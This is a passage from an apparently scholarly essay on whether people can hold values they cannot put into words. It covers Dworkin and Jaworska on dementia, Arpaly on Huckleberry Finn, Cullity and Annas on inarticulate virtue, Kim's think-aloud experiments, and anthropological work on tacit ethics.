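Jaworska's main opponent was the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying good food or softball, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good. People can be mistaken about their critical interests, but hardly about whether they are enjoying a meal. The distinction resembles Taylor's, although Dworkin was asking what is good for people and Taylor was asking what makes them human agents.

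Dworkin discussed a woman called Margo, whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik had met while he was a medical student. *Advance Directives* describes how she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and did not seem to remember people's names. She also seemed very happy. Dworkin concluded that if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in the event of Alzheimer's disease, doctors should follow it.

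Dworkin thought that Margo could no longer form new opinions about what made her life good, because she had lost the necessary sense of her life as a whole. She still had pleasures, but her critical interests were the ones she had formed earlier. He had raised a similar problem in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). A patient may want care that will make him a serious burden to his family. If people generally lead better lives when they are not such a burden, it is unclear whether giving him that care serves his best interests overall.

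According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have convictions with the ability to act on them in complex circumstances. Brain disease can take away the second ability and leave the first. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's may still value her family or believe in helping others, but be too confused to work out what to do about it. Dworkin would say that she has lost her autonomy and that her earlier wishes should govern her treatment. Jaworska replied that the ability to value is enough, because someone else can help her act on her values.

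The dispute matters most when someone's values have changed. Suppose a woman with dementia once valued independence above everything and did not want to live with the condition. She no longer cares about independence but still values her ties to her family, which gives her a strong interest in staying alive. Jaworska would follow her present values. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* notes that Alzheimer's can progress slowly over a long time, so such a conflict may last for years.

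Jaworska's case that the woman still has values is persuasive, but it is harder to show that they should override her earlier ones. *Remaining True to Ourselves* argues that past values can still matter when a person now values simpler things. The woman would once have thought it a terrible loss to stop caring about her independence, and by Jaworska's test this is a sign that independence was one of her values. If she had values before and has values now, the ability to value cannot by itself settle which should prevail. Someone who sides with Dworkin about the document can still accept that she values her family.

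Jaworska's argument does not show that everyone with dementia has values. Margo enjoyed painting, but a person can enjoy an activity without valuing it. Tearing up a picture because it wasn't good enough, or hiding a bad one from visitors, would have been better evidence that she valued painting.

### Caring without reflection

In *Caring and Internality* (2007), Jaworska turned from valuing to caring, which requires less. Frankfurt had used people's ability to reflect on their motives to explain both caring and what makes a motive a person's own. Jaworska objected that young children and people with Alzheimer's can care about things, though many of them reflect very little. Her objection resembles Flanagan's to Taylor, but she also offered an explanation based on a pattern of emotions in place of reflection. As Packard explains, a man who cares about his father is "emotionally tethered"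 to him, so he is happy when his father does well and sad when his father suffers.

Healthy adults also sometimes discover that they care about something. A man may learn how much a friend meant to him only when the friend moves away and he is miserable. If caring required him to have endorsed the attachment already, he would have had nothing to discover. A defender of Frankfurt could reply that the man discovered only a feeling, which becomes his own when he accepts it. On that view, his misery merely happened to him until he accepted it, but people rarely experience missing a friend that way.

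Packard imagines a two-year-old called Amanda who wants to share her toys. She may find sharing fun, or she may care about her friends and know that it will make them happy. She can't explain either motive, but her behaviour might reveal which one she has. If she went on trying to cheer up a crying friend after the game had stopped being fun, she would probably be doing it for the friend.

Packard treats Jaworska's "valuing" and "caring" as roughly the same, and quotes the philosopher Jeffrey Seidman's claim that "valuing just is caring". If that is right, weak evaluators can have values too. Johnston's seeker of fame is delighted when people recognise her and miserable when they forget her, so she cares about fame. The man who lives by comfort may care about his sister without thinking he would be at fault if he stopped. Caring therefore shows that an attachment is lasting and a person's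 own, but not that she judges its object worthy.

### Whether a belief about worth needs words

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a more demanding account in his essay "Valuing" (2011). On his analysis, valuing something involves at least:

- believing that it is good, valuable or worthy
- being liable to feel various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances
- tending to see those emotions as merited or appropriate
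- tending to treat certain facts about it as reasons for acting

Scheffler pointed out that people believe many things to be valuable without valuing them. Someone may think chess is a fine game but never feel anything about it or do anything for it. The seeker of fame has the emotions and treats publicity as a reason for acting, but on Scheffler's analysis she lacks any belief that fame is worthy or that her despair at losing it would be more fitting than indifference.

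Believing that something is worthy need not require putting that belief into words, because people believe many things they have never said, even to themselves. A woman who sits down believes that the chair will hold her, as her surprise would show if it collapsed. A belief about worth is harder to infer from behaviour, because the same behaviour may show only that she likes something. Her behaviour must also give some sign that she distinguishes what she likes from what deserves to be liked.

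The farmer with the sick ewe makes that distinction if he thinks badly of another farmer who sells a sick ewe. Even if Taylor is right that only creatures with language can make it, the farmer can speak and lacks only a ready explanation.

People can also show whether they see their emotions as merited without saying so. A man with a horror of spiders may think his fear silly and ask a friend to help him get over it. If the farmer sold a sick ewe and was ashamed, an offer to cure him of the shame would probably offend him, because he would think he ought to feel it.

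Scheffler's analysis has more trouble with someone who sincerely believes the opposite of what his conduct suggests.

### Why Huckleberry Finn helps Jim

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discussed the best-known case of this kind in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. He then tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his weakness.

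Arpaly argued that Huck acted well, and for a good reason. During their journey, Jim told Huck about his hopes and fears, and Huck came to see him as a person much like himself. Huck never concludes from this that slavery is wrong, or even that he ought to help Jim. But Jim's humanity makes it right to help him, and on Arpaly's reading it also moves Huck to do so. If so, a person can act for a good reason while denying that he has one. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement "akrasia", and call it "inverse akrasia" when the act is better than the judgement.

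Unlike the farmer, Huck has plenty of words of worth, such as "wicked" and "low-down", but he applies them to the best thing he does. If an interviewer asked for his principles, he would defend the rights of slave owners. Taylor allowed that people can state their values wrongly, and Huck's case shows that even a fluent answer can be badly wrong.

The usual reply is that Huck acts from mere sympathy. Jonathan Bennett, in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), described the episode as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and the bad morality he had learned. On this view, Huck's kind impulse happens to lead him to the right act, and he deserves little credit for responding to a moral reason. The novel gives this reply some support, because Huck readily pities people, including Jim's owner and, later, two swindlers whom a mob has tarred and feathered.

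Cullity answers in *Stupid Goodness* that Huck feels more than a brute urge to help. The situation seems to Huck to call for helping Jim, so he sees a reason to help even though he would deny that there is one. Cullity may be right, but this is hard to confirm, because a strong urge can also make an action seem called for.

An earlier scene is better evidence against the sympathy reply. Huck plays a cruel trick on Jim, who had feared that Huck was dead, and Jim tells him that people who shame their friends are trash. Huck takes fifteen minutes to bring himself to apologise, and he is never sorry that he did. People can pity an injured dog without thinking they owe it an apology. By apologising, Huck treats Jim as someone he can wrong, although he has always been taught otherwise.

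But Huck also feels guilty about Jim's owner, and the guilt keeps coming back and makes him miserable. If lasting emotion is evidence of a value, then Huck also has the value he grew up with. Arpaly's argument shows that he responds to a better reason than the ones he would give, but not that he is unaffected by the morality of his town.

On Scheffler's analysis, Huck can value Jim, whom he thinks a good man, but it is harder to say that he values Jim's freedom, since he believes it is wrong to help Jim get it. Replacing Scheffler's belief condition with Cullity's wider one, which requires only that there seem to be a reason, would avoid this difficulty. Something can seem true to a person who does not believe it, as a stick half in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Unlike the stick's appearance, how things seem to Huck is more accurate than what he believes.

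### Reasons that nobody can fully report

Someone with a better upbringing could easily have stated Huck's reason. Ebels-Duggan (2017), in *Beyond Words*, argued that there are reasons no one can fully state. She imagined two students who come to think Shakespeare is a great writer. One memorises a list of great writers that includes him. The other reads the plays, perhaps with a teacher's help, and gradually sees how good they are. The second student may be unable to say what makes the plays great, but he has the better kind of reason for his opinion.

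Ebels-Duggan used the term "direct appreciation" for coming to value something through experience of it. She argued that words cannot fully capture what a student grasps by reading plays. If they could, an expert teacher could use them to teach it to a student who had not read the plays, but no description would be detailed enough to do that. In her view, we come to love people in much the same way, and hearing about a person's good qualities does not make a stranger love him. But she held that loving someone is partly being convinced of his value, so love, unlike a headache, can have a justification as well as causes.

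The Shakespeare example shows that a report cannot replace reading the plays, but not quite that every report must leave out some of the reasons. An explanation of a joke may mention everything that makes it funny without making anyone laugh. Perhaps reading the plays lets the student feel the force of reasons that a very good critic could state. He can still value the plays before he meets such a critic.

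Ebels-Duggan rejected what she called an "ideal of articulacy", according to which people should be able to defend their commitments with arguments, and should revise or suspend those they cannot defend. She imagined a sincere but baffled inquirer who asks why you love a particular person. Whatever qualities you mention, the inquirer can ask why they matter. If a commitment were reasonable only when it could survive every such question, hardly any commitments would be reasonable, and even the conviction that torture is wrong would not be. She concluded that people have no grounds to doubt such commitments just because they cannot report their reasons for them.

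That is convincing about love but too strong as a general rule. A follower of a dishonest preacher may feel certain that the preacher is good but be unable to say what is good about him. If the follower's friends see nothing good in the preacher, his failure to point to anything should worry him. Cullity thinks that people have grounds for doubt when they are persistently unable to describe a reason and others deny that there is one. Ebels-Duggan herself admitted that an inarticulate lover may marry unwisely. She also said that people need some insight into whether their experience justifies a commitment, but did not explain how they would get it.

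The farmer needs her argument less than the lover does, because anyone could state his immediate reason, that the ewe is sick and the buyer doesn't know. It would help him if someone asked why it matters whether buyers know what they are getting. "You just don't" is a poor answer, but few people could give one that would satisfy her baffled inquirer.

Ebels-Duggan's account may also cover some preferences that Taylor would call weak. In a footnote she wondered whether even a love of coffee ice cream is partly a response to reasons, since it makes sense to ask someone why he loves it. If it is, the man who lives by comfort might directly appreciate his warm flat. But he would still not see losing his taste for warmth as a fault, so direct appreciation alone does not make him a strong evaluator.

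### Admirable silence and its limits

Cullity took the phrase "stupidly good" from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where the sight of Eve's innocence leaves Satan briefly speechless and unable to act on his malice. Cullity asked when such a speechless response is a response to a reason. Many skills suggest that people can respond to reasons they cannot put into words. The painter J.M.W. Turner scratched and scrubbed at a wet picture until a ship appeared, but he was famously bad at talking about his work. A kind person may know exactly what to say to ease someone's embarrassment without being able to explain why it works.

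Cullity set three conditions. The person must be sensitive to a fact that is a reason for acting in a certain way. This sensitivity must make it seem to him that there is a reason to act that way. Both must guide him, so that he would adjust what he does to make sure he acts that way. He need not put the fact into words, even to himself.

The farmer meets these conditions if the ewe's sickness and the neighbour's ignorance make the sale seem out of the question to him, and if he would step in when his wife started to accept the money. But a man worried about his reputation could meet them too, because damage to it is also a reason not to sell. The conditions show how someone can respond to a reason without stating it, but not whether the reason is one of worth.

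Cullity thought silence can even be admirable. Some people who risked their lives to hide Jews from the Nazis had little to say about their motives. One of them, Margot, told the political scientist Kristen Monroe, "It's pretty near impossible not to help." Cullity believed the rescuers could have said that people in danger need help, but that they had seen nothing to deliberate about. He took their lack of words to guarantee that their concern was direct. That claim is too strong, because people who do terrible things also sometimes say they never thought about it. The risks the rescuers took for other people are much better evidence of their concern.

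He also described ways in which talking about one's goodness can spoil it. Stalin had a sentence added to his official biography praising his complete lack of vanity. Someone who keeps quiet about his achievements because he wants to be modest is less ridiculous, but still falls short of someone who feels no urge to boast.

Inarticulate goodness has limits, though, the most important being that we owe other people reasons for how we treat them. Cullity imagined blocking someone's driveway in an emergency. He gives notice, apologises and offers compensation, but never explains why. He has responded well to the emergency but failed to show the other person proper respect. The farmer's neighbour might have the same complaint. If all he hears is "you just don't", he may think the farmer dislikes him, whereas "she's sick" would have cleared the matter up.

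Someone who explains badly can still be respectful. Cullity thought an honest attempt could be enough, and that a story or a comparison may convey a reason as well as a statement can. Respect requires the farmer to accept that his neighbour may ask for his reasons, and to try to answer.

There is also a limit to how far people should trust judgements they cannot explain. Psychologists have found that plainly irrelevant things can influence moral judgement, so feeling certain is not enough. A person has more reason to be confident in a judgement if she can say what makes it correct. But Cullity did not think that good people should give way whenever they lose an argument, because someone facing a clever and unscrupulous talker may do better to distrust her debating skills than her conscience.

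Words can also improve people's judgement. A person who has words for both sentimentality and kindness may more easily notice when an apparently kind act is only sentimental. Someone who understands that giving reasons is a way of respecting people can do so to express respect, not just to follow a custom. So Cullity saw articulacy as worth aiming at, even though people can be good without it.

### Whether virtue requires an explanation

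The philosopher Julia Annas argued in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) that virtue, like a practical skill, requires being able to explain what one does, and that someone who cannot explain has only a knack or a routine. Someone learning to build walls cannot just copy the teacher's movements, because the next wall will stand on different ground. He has to understand what the teacher is doing and why, and the teacher has to be able to tell him. In the same way, a child who learns honesty from her parents must come to understand what makes their behaviour honest.

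Annas did not expect virtuous people to be philosophers or to deliberate before every act. An experienced pianist no longer thinks about each finger, but her playing still depends on what she has learned, and she can explain it if someone asks. A brave person, when asked, may say only that somebody needed help. The rescuers easily meet this standard, since their reason was simple and Cullity thought they could have stated it. The farmer might meet it too, if patient questioning could get him to say that the ewe is sick and the buyer doesn't know.

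Her best argument is about new cases. If the farmer's son copies his father without understanding him, he may refuse to sell sick ewes but still hide a crack in the gearbox of a tractor he is selling. Someone who can explain the rule can teach, correct and extend it. An inarticulate person may also extend it correctly, but he and other people will find it harder to learn from each other.

Matt Stichter, an American philosopher who also thinks that virtues are skills, had criticised Annas's earlier papers on the subject in "Ethical Expertise" (2007). He objected that she had taken her idea of skill from Socrates, who expected experts to be able to explain what they do. Research on expertise, including the Dreyfus brothers' work, suggests that experts often cannot. Explaining a skill seems to be a separate ability, since a champion may be a bad coach and a good coach may never have been a champion.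 Stichter developed his own account in *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018).

Stichter is right that the comparison with skill does not establish Annas's requirement, but there may be a different reason for it in ethics. As Cullity argued, people owe explanations to those they affect, so explaining oneself may be part of treating people well, even though playing tennis well does not require it.

Annas was describing virtue, which is much harder to achieve than having a value. Most people who value honesty are not perfectly honest and do not fully understand honesty. If the farmer really cannot explain himself, Annas could conclude that he has not fully learned to be honest, but not that he only weighs his wants. Someone who is still learning to be honest may already care about honesty as something worthy.

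### The marks of valuing

These accounts suggest several things to look for in someone who cannot say what he values. The table applies them to the farmer, supposing he really is honest, and to the man who lives by comfort.

| Mark | Farmer, about cheating buyers | Man who lives by comfort, about his quiet evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion over time | Uneasy when a dishonest sale tempts him, angry when he hears of one | Content when an evening goes well, irritated when noise spoils it |
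| Attention | Notices when a buyer has missed a fault | Notices draughts and loud neighbours |
| Sacrifice | Gives up a good price in a hard winter | Turns down a better-paid job with late hours |
| Regret | Would be ashamed of a dishonest sale even if nobody found out | Is sorry about a lost evening until he has another good one |
| Correcting others | Objects when his son hides a ram's limp | Does not mind if other people live strenuously |

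Both men show emotion, attention and sacrifice. These signs of caring help to distinguish a lasting concern from a whim. They do not show that someone evaluates strongly, since the seeker of fame may sacrifice more than the farmer.

The kind of regret a person feels is more revealing. The man who lives by comfort regrets a lost evening because he missed something pleasant, and another pleasant evening makes up for it. The farmer would not think an honest sale made up for a dishonest one, because he would think he had done something shabby, whether or not he used that word. Jaworska's test of whether someone would mind ceasing to care also distinguishes the two, because only the farmer would mind.

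Correcting others is good evidence that a person holds a standard when he has nothing to gain from doing so. If the farmer objects to a dishonest sale in a distant county, he is probably not protecting his own reputation or his valley's. But some people who hold a standard stay silent because they are shy or think it is not their place to correct others. And a person may correct others because he likes to feel superior, so the evidence is more convincing if he also holds himself to the standard when that is to his disadvantage.

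People can show all of these marks without explaining themselves, but the marks can still favour expressive people. A man who hides his feelings may look as if he has none, and someone in poor health may have few chances to make sacrifices or correct anybody. A missing mark therefore counts against a person only if he had the chance and the means to show it. For someone who cannot speak, the means may include a communication aid.

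The marks also take time to see. Mrs. Rogoff might have had little to say if a doctor had asked about her values during a short appointment. Fran could tell what mattered to her because Fran was there whenever Mrs. Rogoff became upset about the cooking and could see whether a small task in the kitchen helped.

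## Whether the account fits other cultures and classes, 2002–2016

Fran knew what it means to take pride in a kitchen, so she understood why Mrs. Rogoff became upset. Someone from another country or class might watch just as patiently and misunderstand. Most of Taylor's examples, such as the Frenchman torn between his mother and the Resistance or the man ashamed of eating too much cake, come from a world he knew well. He may have described how educated Westerners judge themselves and wrongly assumed that everyone does the same.

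This charge of parochialism comes in two forms. The first is that contrasts such as noble and base, or dignified and degrading, may belong to traditions that other peoples do not share. The second is that stating one's values may itself be a local custom. Someone could accept that every people ranks ways of life by worth and still deny that every people expects its members to explain the ranking.

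### A universal form with local content

Taylor replied to the charge about content that only the form of strong evaluation is universal. Most of *Sources of the Self* is a history of how certain goods became important in the West, including the inner life and the dignity of ordinary work and family. He would hardly have written that history if he thought everyone had always valued these goods. His general claim was that people always live by some framework of higher and lower. A warrior who wants his tribe to sing about him and a father who wants a decent family life both think some ways of living are higher than others, though they disagree about which.

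The American anthropologist Jean Briggs discovered how much the content of these standards can differ when she lived with the Utku, a small Inuit group in the Canadian Arctic, in the 1960s. As she recounts in *Never in Anger* (1970), visiting sport fishermen had damaged one of the group's canoes and wanted to borrow another. Briggs objected angrily on her hosts' behalf. Many Americans would have thought this brave, but the Utku thought losing one's temper was childish, and they politely avoided her for months. They judged her by a standard she was supposed to meet however angry she felt, so it had the form Taylor described, although it condemned something he might have admired.

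If strong evaluation fitted every rule, the concept would tell us little. Suppose a man never eats a certain animal because his people forbid it. If he only fears that the meat will make him ill, he is evaluating weakly, like the man who gives up cake because of his cholesterol. If he would be ashamed to eat it even after a healer had made it safe, he is evaluating strongly. An anthropologist who records only that he avoids the meat cannot tell whether he is evaluating weakly or strongly. Taylor's claim is therefore about what people feel and think, and it could be false.

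There is good evidence for it at the level of whole societies. In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed distinguishing right from wrong among the features he believed every known society had. But a society can make this distinction even if a few of its members only weigh their wants, so Brown's list does not rule out the man who lives by comfort.

Taylor's idea of depth is harder to extend to everyone. He thought a strong evaluator considers what sort of person a desire would make him. A son may be certain of what he owes his father without ever asking what sort of person he wants to be. In his 1994 reply, Taylor required only a sense that some goals are higher, which this son has. The reply does not answer the other form of the charge, because it leaves open whether people everywhere state and examine their values.

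### A sense of injustice without stated principles

That practice may be unusual even among Westerners. The German philosopher Axel Honneth argued in "Moral Consciousness and Class Domination" (1982) that social theorists had overlooked the morality of subordinate classes because they looked for stated principles. He thought that people in these classes mostly have a sense of injustice, which shows when they disapprove of particular wrongs, and that they seldom work it into a general account of how society should be.

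Honneth explained this by their circumstances, not by a lack of ability. People with power have a reason to develop general principles, because they have to justify their position to others and to themselves. People without power rarely have to do this, and they have less access to the schools and public debates where others learn to make general statements and win approval for doing so. Bernstein had similarly explained the speech of working-class children by the situations they were used to.

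Honneth drew on historians such as E. P. Thompson, who had studied English food riots in "The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century" (1971). When bread was expensive, crowds sometimes seized grain, sold it at a price they considered fair, and gave the money to the owner. Sometimes they also returned the empty sacks. If they had cared only about eating, they would have kept the money. By paying, the rioters showed that they accepted the owner's right to a fair price, but not to whatever price he could get.

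These rioters gave some reasons for their actions, appealing to old laws and customs that protected buyers in the market. It was mainly historians who overlooked their morality, having thought of a riot as a reaction to hunger. Honneth's contrast between classes is also too neat. William Lovett, a cabinetmaker, drafted most of the People's Charter of 1838, which set out six demands for political reform, and working people supported it in huge numbers. Many well-off people, meanwhile, recognise injustice but could not say what justice is.

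Disapproval is also an imprecise guide to what someone values. Suppose two workers are furious when their employer cuts wages. One thinks that pay should cover what a family needs, and the other thinks that an employer should keep a bargain. Both may say "It's not right" and walk out together, but they would disagree if the employer had kept the bargain while prices doubled. A third worker may simply resent losing money. He would probably not object to a bonus at a workmate's expense, whereas someone with a sense of injustice might refuse it.

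Sometimes nobody has a suitable word. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker discussed such a case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor had repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit and had to say why she had left, she could not find a way to describe what he had done. She wrote that her reasons were personal, and the office turned her down. Women with similar experiences met to discuss her case and settled on the term "sexual harassment".

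Wood knew that the professor was wronging her, and gave up her job over it, before she had the term. An official who read only her form would have found no complaint. With the term, other women could recognise what had happened to them and make a complaint that an employer or a court would understand.

### Thinking aloud and thinking silently

Wood was at a loss because a word was missing. People may also differ in how easily they can think while talking. The psychologist Kim (2002), in *We Talk, Therefore We Think?*, tested the common Western assumption that talking helps people to think. She observed that many American universities worried about Asian students' silence in class and tried to make them better thinkers by getting them to speak. She argued that East Asian traditions more often associate silence with clear thought.

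In her first experiment, 34 East Asian American and 41 European American students at Stanford worked on twenty difficult puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard reasoning test. Each puzzle shows a grid of abstract figures with one missing, and the test-taker chooses the figure that completes it. About half the students in each group said their thoughts aloud as they worked. All the students were native English speakers, and each worked alone so that shyness in front of an experimenter would matter less.

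Kim repeated the comparison with 45 students at another university, who solved ten puzzles in silence and then ten while thinking aloud. In a third experiment, with 86 Stanford students, some thought aloud during the second half while others recited the alphabet. Reciting the alphabet makes it hard to talk silently to oneself, so it should interfere most with people who think in words.

| Experiment | What students said aloud | East Asian Americans: correct answers in silence, then while talking | European Americans: correct answers in silence, then while talking |
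|---|---|---|---|
| First (20 puzzles, different students in each condition) | Their thoughts | 12.35, 9.24 | 9.35, 9.76 |
| Second (10 puzzles in each condition) | Their thoughts | 5.27, 4.45 | 3.30, 4.17 |
| Third (10 puzzles in each condition) | Their thoughts | 6.18, 4.73 | 4.85, 5.30 |
| Third (10 puzzles in each condition) | The alphabet | 5.50, 5.09 | 5.05, 3.73 |

Thinking aloud made the East Asian Americans do worse in all three experiments. It made the European Americans do better in the second and had no clear effect on them in the others. Only the European Americans did clearly worse when reciting the alphabet. Kim concluded that the European Americans had been solving the puzzles partly in words and only had to say those words aloud, while the East Asian Americans had the extra task of turning their thoughts into words.

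The first experiment shows how a fluency bias could go unnoticed. Among those who worked in silence, the East Asian Americans got three more puzzles right than the European Americans. Among those who thought aloud, the two groups did about equally well. A tester who had made everyone think aloud would have seen no difference between the groups and no sign that anything was wrong with the test.

The samples were small, with about twenty American students in each condition. Kim also found that students who believed talking helps thinking tended to benefit more from talking, but their answers to her questions about that belief were not very consistent with one another. She acknowledged that such correlations could not show that culture had caused the difference, and that the results might not extend to other tasks.

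She extended the research in *Culture and the Cognitive and Neuroendocrine Responses to Speech* (2008). Visiting students from Taiwan and Japan, speaking their own languages, did worse at a difficult pattern-matching game when they thought aloud, but not at an easy version. On difficult puzzles, talking added 2.3 minutes to East Asian Americans' time and 0.8 minutes to European Americans' time, while on easy puzzles it slowed both groups about equally. In the last of the three studies, the East Asian Americans' scores were only slightly lower when they talked, and the drop could easily have been due to chance. These results support the original finding but come from the same researcher.

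The effect of talking also depends on factors other than culture. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's puzzles. People who are silent may also still be thinking in words. Uchiyama (2026), in *Cultural Variation in the Structure of Internal Representations*, gave a questionnaire about inner speech and mental images to 467 people in China and 100 in Japan, and compared their answers with those of Americans. In the Chinese answers, some kinds of inner speech could not be separated statistically from picturing written characters. Someone who thinks partly by picturing written words is hard to classify as either a verbal or a non-verbal thinker.

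People also differ in how much they say when asked to think aloud. In *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, Güss (2018) described a study in which people in five countries directed firefighters in a twelve-minute computer simulation. Germans made 103 statements on average, Brazilians 88, Americans 82, Filipinos 69 and Indians 49. Lower counts do not mean that people had fewer thoughts. Güss suggested that people in some cultures learn to keep quiet until they have something worth saying, and he left open whether the think-aloud method works equally well everywhere.

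Kim's experiments show that having to say one's thoughts aloud while working can make a capable person perform worse, and that the tester may not notice. But the experiments used Raven's test, and solving puzzles differs from thinking about what one values. Talking might interfere more with thinking about values, because questions about values have no correct answer that a person can check, though nobody can infer this from Raven's test. The experiments also did not test requests for reasons, which differ from requests to think aloud. As Güss points out, asking someone why he did something intervenes in his thinking, because it calls for an explanation he might not otherwise have produced.

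People seem to acquire the habit of reasoning aloud with others more easily than the averages from the firefighting study might suggest. In *Collaborative reasoning in China and Korea*, Dong, Anderson and colleagues introduced schoolchildren to open discussions that the children managed themselves. The children adapted quickly and smoothly, although adults had usually dominated discussion in their homes and classrooms. They evidently had the ability for this kind of talk but had been given few occasions to use it.

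### Peoples who do not claim to know other minds

Some communities have a rule against speculating about other people's thoughts and feelings, a kind of talk that interviewers rely on. In 2008 the anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey edited a collection of essays on what they called the opacity of other minds. In many Pacific societies, people say that nobody can know what another person thinks or feels, and they avoid guessing aloud. If someone asks why a neighbour left the village, the proper answer is "I don't know" or "Ask him".

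They can still work out what others think. They cooperate, tease and deceive one another, which would be nearly impossible otherwise. The rule mainly governs what people may claim to know. Rupert Stasch, one of the contributors, argued that among the Korowai of West Papua it concerns personal independence, because claiming to know another person's mind means claiming authority over him. If so, the silence itself expresses a value, and a Korowai man who declines to explain his brother's motives may be showing him respect.

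The rule also doesn't stop people from having values or talking about their own. But an interviewer who asks what people in the village care about is asking each person to speak for the others, and an interviewer who suggests what a hesitant speaker means is speaking for him. The anthropologists Elinor Ochs and Bambi Schieffelin found in the 1980s that Kaluli mothers in Papua New Guinea did not put their babies' babbling into words, as many American mothers do, because they believed nobody could know what the babies meant. A person who grew up with this custom might find it presumptuous when a stranger finishes his thought.

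In some of these societies, people also judge conduct without asking much about motives. Alessandro Duranti described a Samoan village council that attacked one of its orators because he had announced a visit and gifts from a politician who then failed to come. The speakers showed little interest in whether he had meant to mislead them. People can judge acts as well as desires to be worthy or unworthy, so this is not necessarily a counterexample to Taylor's account, although he usually described strong evaluation as a judgement about desires. The council apparently thought that an orator should not let the village be humiliated. Whether that was a judgement of worth or a way of assigning liability, like a fine for a late library book, depends on whether its members thought less of the orator afterwards.

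Robbins's own research shows more clearly how people can judge desires without habitually stating their values. In the early 1990s he lived among the Urapmin, a community of about 390 people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, and he described them in *Becoming Sinners* (2004). The Urapmin distrusted words as a guide to what was in someone's heart and paid more attention to what people did and gave. Two people who had quarrelled could make peace by exchanging goods of equal value.

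The Urapmin also distinguished wilfulness, which meant pushing for what one wanted, from lawful conduct, which meant respecting what one owed to others. Both had a place in a good life, since nobody could start a new village or arrange a marriage without some pushing. In 1977 a Christian revival spread through the community. The new religion condemned wilfulness altogether and required people to confess their sins in words. Many Urapmin now felt sinful for having desires that their ordinary lives required.

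The Urapmin case supports both Taylor and his critics. Before the revival, the Urapmin judged their desires by a standard, as Taylor would have predicted. But the duty to look into one's heart and report what one found came with a particular religion at a particular time, and they already had values before then.

### Whether ethics is mostly tacit

Anthropologists have disagreed about whether cases like this are typical. Michael Lambek, a Canadian anthropologist, edited *Ordinary Ethics* (2010), a collection that treats ethics as part of everyday action, not as a separate subject for special occasions. In *Immanence of Ethics* (2013), he based this view on human sociality and language rather than reason or biology. For example, someone who makes a promise gives other people a standard for judging what he does next, even if no one mentions ethics.

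Veena Das, who has spent many years studying poor neighbourhoods in Delhi, also looks for ethics in small acts. In her contribution to Lambek's collection, she wrote about the marriage of a Hindu man and a Muslim woman. Their relatives made room for the marriage bit by bit, by adjusting how they spoke and behaved at home, without declaring that they believed in tolerance. In a 2012 essay she argued more generally that people achieve a moral life through this kind of attention to others, not by rising above everyday life to consult principles.

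Language still matters. Rumsey (2010), in *Ethics, Language, and Human Sociality*, thought it no accident that the only species with ethics also has language. That fits Taylor's claim that only creatures who speak can have standards of worth. But people can use language all their lives to promise, thank, scold and apologise without ever listing their values.

Critics of ordinary ethics worry that if ethics is in everything, it becomes hard to distinguish from habit. In "Moral Breakdown and the Ethical Demand" (2007), Jarrett Zigon used "morality" for the dispositions people normally live by without reflection, and "ethics" for the conscious work they do when something goes wrong and those dispositions no longer tell them what to do. On this view, the farmer who says "you just don't" is moral but not yet ethical. He would have to think ethically if, for instance, his family would lose the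 farm unless he sold the ewe.

Zigon is right that such moments are revealing, because they separate motives that are mixed together in ordinary life. But values exist before such moments, since the farmer would find the choice painful only if honest dealing already mattered to him.

James Laidlaw argued in *The Subject of Virtue* (2014) that ethics involves freedom, meaning people's capacity to step back from what they do and ask whether they should do it. He did not think this capacity was peculiar to the West. He had studied Jains in Jaipur, India, who are taught to avoid harming any living thing, however small. They regularly perform a rite of confession in which they review the harm they have done. Much of the rite is in an ancient language that many of them do not understand.

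The Jain rite counts against the views that self-examination is a Western invention and that it means finding one's own words. A woman may recite a formula she cannot translate while thinking seriously about the insects she has killed in her kitchen. Her neighbour may recite it with her mind on something else, and a recording of the rite would not distinguish them.

Michael Lempert objected in "No Ordinary Ethics" (2013) that Lambek and Das had made ethics look too easy to find. He argued that an act counts as ethical only if people make it count, through how they present it and how others respond. If a Delhi aunt cooks separately for a Muslim niece, her relatives may take it as kindness or as an insult, and may settle which it was only by what they say and do later. This is a useful warning to observers, but it concerns what an act comes to mean in public, and the aunt may have meant it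 kindly even if everyone takes it badly.

Webb Keane took a position between the two sides in *Ethical Life* (2016). He accepted that much of ethics is tacit, but pointed out that people everywhere sometimes have to account for themselves, because others complain, accuse them or ask what they think they are doing. In *Four Lectures on Ethics* (2020), by Lambek, Das and colleagues, he lectured on the different stances people can take towards ethical life, such as being caught up in a situation or viewing it from outside, as a judge or a reformer does. In *What Does Ordinary Ethics Look Like?*, her lecture for the same book, Das thought that such disagreements among anthropologists affect their fieldwork as well as their theories.

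Keane's point limits the charge that articulation is a local custom. If people everywhere have to answer complaints, then giving reasons for what one does is not a Western habit. It seems more local to expect a person to be able to tell a stranger, in general terms and when no one has complained, what he values in life. The farmer might explain himself well to a neighbour who accused him of bad faith and still have nothing to say to an interviewer.

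### A rebuke without a word of reproach

People may also express a value in a form that an outsider does not recognise. The American anthropologist Keith Basso described such a case in *Wisdom Sits in Places* (1996), his book about the Western Apache of Arizona. In 1977 a seventeen-year-old Apache woman went to a girl's coming-of-age ceremony with her hair in large pink plastic curlers. Women were supposed to wear their hair loose out of respect for the ceremony. Nobody mentioned it to her at the time.

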